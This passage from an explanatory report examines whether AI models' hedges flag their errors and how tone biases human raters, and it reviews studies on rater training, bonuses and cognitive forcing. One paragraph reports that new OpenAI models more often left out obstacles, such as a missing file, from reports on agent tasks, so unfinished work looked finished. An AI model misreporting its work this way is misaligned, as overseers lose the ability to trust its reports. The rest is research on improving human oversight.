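A reviewer could find nearly as many errors by choosing answers by subject instead of wording. The models got 57.4% of specialist questions wrong (those on subjects such as medicine, law and common misconceptions), compared with 34.0% of general ones. A reviewer who read 172 randomly chosen answers to specialist questions would find about 99 errors, only 11 fewer than by reading the hedged answers. Before building a review system around hedges, a developer should therefore compare them with simpler ways of setting priorities.

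How well hedging signals errors also varies between models. Gemma 4 31B left 60.8% of its wrong answers unhedged, while Nemotron 3 Super left 82.5% unhedged. A review process that relies on hedging and works tolerably with one model could miss many more errors with another.

Sadi and colleagues removed key details from half their questions, so errors were more common than in many real uses. The next table keeps the same hedging rates but changes how often the models are wrong.

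| Share of all answers that are wrong | Hedged answers per 1,000 | Errors found among them | Errors missed | Unhedged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44.4% | 172 | 110 | 334 | 40% |
| 10% | 125 | 25 | 75 | 8.6% |
| 1% | 112 | 2 | 8 | 0.8% |

With a more accurate model, the reviewer reads almost as many hedged answers but finds far fewer errors in them. At an error rate of 1%, about one hedged answer in 45 is wrong. A reviewer who keeps finding no errors might stop taking hedges seriously. The lower rows are illustrations rather than predictions, because a real model's hedging would probably change along with its accuracy.

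### Why an unhedged answer still needs checking

The last column shows that an answer without a hedge is only slightly safer than an average answer. A hedge multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by about 2.2 (24.7 ÷ 11.1), while the lack of one multiplies them by about 0.85 (75.3 ÷ 88.9).

The absence of visible doubt can be more informative if a model flags most of its errors. In Kou and colleagues' test of OLMo-3 RL-Zero, the absence of "wait" multiplied the odds of a planted error by about 0.35. But that figure applies to simple arithmetic mistakes in one version of one model. If a model never writes "wait", the word's absence carries no information.

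A developer could rely on unhedged answers only if models hedged much more accurately than these do. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, and the developer wants no more than 1% of unhedged answers to be wrong. If the model still hedged 11.1% of its right answers, it would have to hedge about 92% of its wrong ones. Correctly placed hedges do help people find errors, but to place them that reliably, a model would need to detect nearly all of its own mistakes.

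A reviewer who saw only the models' answers to incomplete questions would have had little warning that the models were guessing. One such question was "Of which tribe was this chief?", with no chief named. When a detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed what the user meant, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong. Only 27 of the 471 answers mentioned the missing detail or stated what the model had assumed. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

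Reviewers can reasonably check hedged answers first if the developer has checked that, for that model and task, hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones. Even then, they should only use hedges to rank answers with similar stakes. In Sadi and colleagues' data, a hedged answer had a 64% chance of being wrong and an unhedged one about 40%. If a wrong medicine dose does ten times as much harm as a wrong capital city, the expected harm from an unhedged dose (0.40 × 10 = 4.0) is over six times that from a hedged capital (0.64 × 1 = 0.64), so the reviewer should check the dose first.

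The reviewer also has to check some unhedged answers. A random sample of 100 would show roughly how many errors hedging fails to flag. If 40 were wrong, the true error rate among unhedged answers would probably be between about 30% and 50%, which is precise enough to rule out accepting the rest unread. Without this sample, the reviewer would see only the errors in hedged answers and might conclude that the system was working well.

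Hedges may not help people spot harmful answers to harmful requests. If a model gives working instructions for getting into a neighbour's bank account, the instructions are dangerous because they are correct, so there is no factual error for the model to be unsure about. Sadi and colleagues studied whether hedges mark false answers, and their results don't suggest that hedges would mark harmful ones.

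Silence is also a problem when an AI agent reports on a task it has carried out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that in two tests the company's new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Where they remain, a report can make unfinished work look finished, with no hedge or "wait" to prompt a closer look. The reviewer would have to open the files and run the tests to find out what the agent had left undone.

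## Can rater training or a different task correct the bias?

Developers could train raters to look past tone, or change the task so that tone matters less. Researchers have tested parts of both approaches, mostly on people deciding whether to follow an AI's advice. Paid raters make similar judgments, so these results are a useful guide, but they don't show that either approach works for safety ratings.

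### Experience without feedback

Experiments published in November 2026 suggest that experience alone teaches raters very little about which answers to distrust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong one with others. In the fifth, it argued against whatever the student had answered. The table shows how many students switched to its answer.

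| Student's first answer to the fifth question | Feedback after each conversation | Chatbot had always been right | Chatbot had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no significant difference to how often students followed the chatbot's fifth answer. In the second row's experiment, students who had talked to the unreliable chatbot said afterwards that it had been wrong more often, but they followed it just as much. The first two rows come from separate experiments, and the last two come from a third experiment that assigned feedback at random.

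Feedback took little time, since the conversations in the first experiment averaged just over a minute, but it didn't fully protect people. When students were unsure, 61% still followed a chatbot that they had just seen get four questions wrong. Feedback also made students more likely to trust a chatbot that had been right so far. In the third experiment, the chatbot's fifth answer was always wrong, and a chatbot with a perfect record until then misled 67% of students who had received feedback but only 38% of those who hadn't. Training in which the assertive answers happened to be right could therefore make raters easier to mislead.

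Jones and colleagues varied the chatbot's accuracy, not its tone. Li and Steyvers' experiment with moving dots is closer to calibration training, because people had to learn what an AI's stated confidence meant. When the AI was overconfident, people accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first 10 rounds and 19% in the last 10. In those last 10 rounds, they also accepted 92% of its correct answers. The session, with 50 rounds of feedback, took about nine minutes.

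To see what people had learned, the researchers fitted a formula to their judgments:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence

Here b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence score. With the overconfident AI, the average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while w rose from roughly 0.55 to 2.8. At the start, someone with the average values would treat a stated confidence of 60% as a 70% chance that the AI was right, and a stated 90% as an 86% chance. By the end, they would treat 60% as a 32% chance and 90% as a 99% chance. So people learned to discount the AI's less confident claims without distrusting all of them.

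Both experiments ended after one session, so we don't know whether the learning lasted. Neither tested whether people could apply it to a different task. Raters would also have to interpret words instead of percentages.

### Asking raters about named errors

In Hosking and colleagues' study, one group of crowdworkers checked outputs for errors and gave each output an overall score, while a separate group gave only the score. In almost every case, the first group's scores correlated more closely than the second group's with the errors the first group had marked. The researchers call this a priming effect, meaning that looking for particular errors made raters give them more weight.

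Besides priming, the difference between the groups could come from who supplied the error labels. The first group supplied both the labels and the scores, so someone who disliked an output could have marked more errors and also scored it lower. The second group's scores came from people who hadn't supplied the labels, which would weaken the correlation even if the checklist had no effect.

The average scores changed little. Across the five sources of text in the first experiment, the groups differed by at most 0.13 on the five-point scale. But the order at the top changed. Raters who gave only a score slightly preferred a model called Falcon to one called MPT, while those who checked for errors preferred MPT. Crowdworkers had marked inconsistencies in 8.1% of Falcon's outputs and 3.1% of MPT's, so the checklist may have helped, although score differences this small could also be due to chance.

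Even if the checklist did change the scores, it may not have made them less sensitive to tone. In the later tone experiment, the crowd missed more factual errors in assertive outputs than in outputs with any other tone. If an overall score depended more on error labels like these, tone could also bias it through the labels.

### Warnings and bonuses

A developer could tell raters to ignore tone. A similar instruction greatly reduced GPT-4o mini's errors in the token refusal test, but people may follow it less reliably. Hosking and colleagues told their raters to judge each kind of error separately, and explained that correct but irrelevant information should pass the factual check. Raters still marked more factual errors in off-topic outputs. Jones and colleagues warned students that the chatbot might be wrong and told them to think critically. These instructions weren't enough in either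 study, and we can't tell how much they helped because neither study had a group without them.

Raters may also have a financial reason to rely on tone. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model the choice between accepting an AI's answer and working it out. Applied to a rater choosing between going by tone and checking the facts, their model predicts that the rater will go by tone if:

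p(right by tone) ≥ p(right by checking) − λ ÷ (γ + β)

Here λ is the cost of the effort, γ is the reward for a right verdict, and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a right verdict earns 30p, a wrong one costs nothing, and checking takes effort worth 6p. The last term is then 0.20, so a rater who would be right 80% of the time by checking has no reason to check if tone gives the right verdict at least 60% of the time. Hosking and colleagues' raters earned a fixed fee per pair, so apart from passing the attention checks, they had no financial incentive to be right.

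Holstein and colleagues tested whether bonuses help by giving 180 people five minutes to identify objects in distorted images. Participants could see an AI's suggestion and its confidence. One group earned the same reward for every correct answer. The other groups earned less for a correct answer but got a bonus for solving an image themselves, either on every image or only on those where the AI was unsure.

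| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's suggestion without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Chose to solve the image but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

The bonuses sharply reduced reliance but barely affected accuracy. Many people claimed the bonus by choosing to solve the image and then repeating the AI's suggestion. The targeted bonus did raise accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on images where people tend to outperform the AI, but it also increased mental effort and slowed people down.

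The targeted bonus raised accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations overall and by 0.25 on the images that favoured people. The paper reports both gains as highly significant, which is hard to accept because differences that small could easily be due to chance with 60 people in each group. The fall in reliance is far too large to be due to chance.

A developer could adapt the targeted bonus by mixing in answers whose correct verdict is known, including some with a misleading tone, and paying raters for correct verdicts on those. Paying for every reported error instead would encourage raters to invent errors. This is only a proposal, and Beck and colleagues' bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference.

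### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Tone can't influence a judgment that someone makes before reading the answer. *Cognitive forcing* designs make people think before they can accept an AI's suggestion, for example by having them answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several of these designs on 199 people, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal and replace it. The AI was right 75% of the time.

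| | AI suggestion with explanation | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it chose the wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| Found the right ingredient on those questions | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Found the right ingredient on all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing people to think reduced their reliance on wrong advice by 16 points (0.36 standard deviations), but they were no more accurate overall. The figures imply that their accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on questions where the AI was right. That might be an acceptable trade-off in safety rating, where missing a harmful answer usually matters more than rejecting a harmless one. Each person took part only once, for about 15 minutes on average, so the experiment doesn't show whether the habit lasted.

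These designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

The choice of question also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before they saw its draft. Asking them to identify the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Asking how the result would change if a step were different worked less well, although people thought it was more helpful. A developer therefore shouldn't choose a method by asking raters which they like. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that combining the two questions may be ineffective or even harmful.

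In the bleach example, a rater could record whether the mixture is safe, and why, before reading the model's answer. This works less well when the rater doesn't know what a good answer would contain.

### A training routine

A training programme could combine the parts that have worked separately, as in the routine proposed below. Its value would depend on the retest.

1. **Write matched versions.** Start with answers that experts have already judged, half correct and half wrong. Write plain, hedged and confident versions of each, changing nothing else, and have a second person confirm that the claims are the same.
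2. **Test raters without feedback.** Each rater sees only one version of each answer, in random order, so that the comparison doesn't give away the purpose.
3. **Practise with feedback.** After each verdict, show the right one with the evidence for it. For the hedged bleach advice, the feedback would say that the mixture does release chlorine and that "I'm not sure" doesn't change this.
4. **Retest on new answers and unseen cues.** If raters practised with hedges and confident wording, include apologies and a "wait". Give no feedback, and repeat the test some weeks later.
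5. **Compare with ordinary practice.** A second group of raters should get the same amount of feedback on unaltered answers. Otherwise, an improvement might come from practice alone.

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) is a precedent for the first step. It rewrote responses in a more receptive tone and used an automated audit to check that the rewritten human comments kept their original conclusions. People preferred the new versions, and adjusting for length hardly changed that result. Hedges also add words, so the same adjustment would be useful here.

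Practice should include answers where tone and truth conflict, but not only those. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) introduces 500 test items for LLM judges in which wrong answers sound certain ("It is definitively established that...") and correct ones sound doubtful. These are good models for individual practice items, but a rater who saw only such items could get every verdict right by choosing the hedged answer, without checking any facts. Practice should therefore include equal numbers of correct and wrong answers in each tone, so that tone doesn't indicate which answers are correct.

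If the first test, the practice and the retest each used 60 answers, each rater would have to give 180 verdicts. At a minute and a half per verdict, roughly the pace of Hosking and colleagues' raters, this would take four and a half hours and cost about £59 per rater at £13 an hour. Li and Steyvers' participants took nine minutes because they only had to interpret a number.

For safety ratings, the answers would be harmful or harmless instead of wrong or correct. Feedback would then need to be based on judgments that experts agree on, and to account for warnings that make an answer safer.

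### Scoring bias and overcorrection

A simple bias score for each cue is the share of answers the rater accepts with the cue minus the share they accept in the plain version. Each share should cover equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. A score of zero means the cue doesn't make the rater more lenient or stricter on average. The table shows five hypothetical raters' acceptance rates for hedged, plain and confident answers, in that order.

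| Rater | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Hedge score | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60%, 85%, 90% | 20%, 35%, 50% | −20 | +10 |
| After successful training | 85%, 85%, 85% | 20%, 20%, 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Now distrusts confident answers | 85%, 85%, 55% | 25%, 25%, 5% | 0 | −25 |
| Now distrusts hedged answers more | 40%, 85%, 85% | 10%, 25%, 25% | −30 | 0 |
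| Now distrusts everything | 50%, 50%, 50% | 10%, 10%, 10% | 0 | 0 |

For the untrained rater, the plain acceptance rate is 60% (the average of 85% and 35%) and the hedged rate is 40%, which gives a score of −20. The third rater has overcorrected and now distrusts confident answers. The fourth is more biased against hedged answers than the untrained rater. Both miss few errors in the tone they distrust, so a developer who tracked only missed errors might think the training had worked.

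The last rater favours neither tone but rejects half of all correct answers, so the bias scores need to be read with the acceptance rates. The score can also stay at zero when a cue makes a rater accept fewer correct answers and more wrong ones, because the two changes cancel out.

Training that focuses on errors might produce this general distrust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had some people correct the boxes that a system drew around objects in photographs. These people thought the system less accurate than people who only marked its classifications right or wrong, although it was equally accurate for both groups. The researchers found no such effect in a more subjective task, choosing the words that best identified a text's topic. Practice with plenty of correct answers might help raters avoid becoming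 too strict.

With 20 answers in each version and acceptance rates near 80% and 20%, an individual rater's bias score would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. For the average across 50 raters, the margin would be about 3.5 points, or somewhat more if their biases differ. A 60-answer retest can therefore show whether the training works for the group, but not whether a particular rater is unbiased.

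If raters choose between two answers, a developer can show them a plain and a hedged version of the same answer and allow no ties. An unbiased rater would choose each about half the time. If the hedged version wins only 30% of these comparisons, the bias on the scale used earlier for reward models is ln(0.30 ÷ 0.70), or about −0.85. These pairs should be rare because raters may guess their purpose.

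### Separate questions for content and tone

Raters may be less tempted to mark an unsure-sounding answer as wrong if they can record its tone separately. People selected for their ability to judge tone can do so fairly consistently. Rathi and colleagues had 15 people per language rate the certainty of 15 outputs, then kept the six most accurate for the full task. Those annotators agreed with the final category between 79% and 93% of the time, depending on the language.

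Asking raters separate questions takes longer, and ratings of off-topic outputs showed that a bad impression on one question can affect the answer to the next. A developer who kept only the content rating would also lose information about whether the doubt was justified. Developers could add a third question about whether the answer sounds as sure as the evidence allows. Raters could then give credit for a hedge on an open question and mark down a hedge on settled facts, such as the chemistry of bleach.

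### Rewriting answers in a neutral tone

A language model could remove hedges, apologies and emphatic wording before raters see an answer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested style rewrites on LLM judges that favoured their own outputs. Humorous rewrites reduced this bias from 2.0% to 1.2% for a large model and from 8.4% to 5.9% for a small one. This is only indirect support, because the judges weren't people and the bias concerned authorship rather than doubt.

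Rewriting an answer in neutral wording can also change what it claims. Removing the doubt from "this mushroom is possibly edible" leaves "this mushroom is edible", which could kill someone. The visibly hesitant bleach advice would lose its mistaken first mention of hydrogen, even though users would read it. A developer could reduce this problem by having one group rate the rewritten answer for facts and another rate the original for safety. Someone would still have to check that the rewriting hasn't introduced or corrected an error.

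### Requiring evidence

The task could require raters to cite a source for each important claim or compare the answer with a trusted one. In research that Palod and colleagues review, sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers, while confidence scores improved people's trust without improving their decisions.

The check has to be easy enough to be worth doing. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation. A link to the exact sentence that supports a claim will therefore probably help more than an instruction to search the web.

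In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used a demanding version of this method to judge AI work on freelance projects. Trained evaluators compared each result with a professional's work and justified their verdicts in writing. Detailed checklists had often been inadequate because work could satisfy every item and still be unacceptable.

The evaluators' agreement rate of more than 94% isn't strong evidence that the method was reliable, because even the best AI agent tested at the time succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of its projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

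Evidence checks take time and favour claims that are easy to look up. A rater might penalise appropriate doubt by failing a careful answer to an unsettled question because no source confirms it. For harmful requests, evidence that the instructions work shows that they are dangerous, so the rater still needs a separate safety question.

### Using several raters

Combining several raters' judgments can correct one person's carelessness, but not a bias they share. If each rater has a 70% chance of accepting a particular confidently stated error, a majority of three independent raters will accept it 78% of the time. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, the error labels combined four annotations per output, and the tone experiment used a similar method. The raters' combined judgments still missed most of the errors in assertive text.

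Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and paid specialists, or carefully combining several people's verdicts, but they didn't test either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, lists second opinions among the methods with positive results. Second opinions would probably help most if the second rater saw a different version of the answer or had a different bias.

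A majority vote also discards uncertainty among the raters. If only one of three raters finds a real error, the recorded verdict is still "correct". Developers could keep the individual verdicts and send an answer to an expert whenever a rater supplies evidence of a serious fault.

### Adjusting the results

A developer can leave the rating task unchanged and correct for tone afterwards. *WorldPM* (2025) does something similar for style when it evaluates models of human preference. It adds a weighted measure of the style differences between two answers to the difference in their scores, to compare the models without crediting them for matching people's taste in style.

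In ordinary rating data, hedged answers may get lower scores partly because they are wrong more often, as they were in Sadi and colleagues' data. Adjusting the ratings so that hedged and unhedged answers had the same average would therefore remove a real difference in accuracy along with any bias. A developer could avoid this by estimating the weight raters give to hedging from the training tests, where matched versions differ only in wording, and then applying that weight to ordinary ratings.

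Adjusting ratings for style sometimes leaves almost no usable information about content, and the developer then needs to collect new ratings. *Style over Substance: A Shortcut Audit of Emotion-Description Preference Evaluation* (2026) examined people's choices between descriptions of emotions. A predictor that never saw the descriptions scored 65.5 at guessing which one people preferred, where chance is about 50. After the researchers removed the influence of style, a model that read the descriptions scored 50.5.

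Even a well-estimated adjustment applies the same average correction to every rater. It would wrongly change the verdicts of unbiased raters, and it can't identify which confident answers were wrong. It could make a comparison between two models fairer, but it wouldn't stop a rater from approving a dangerous answer.
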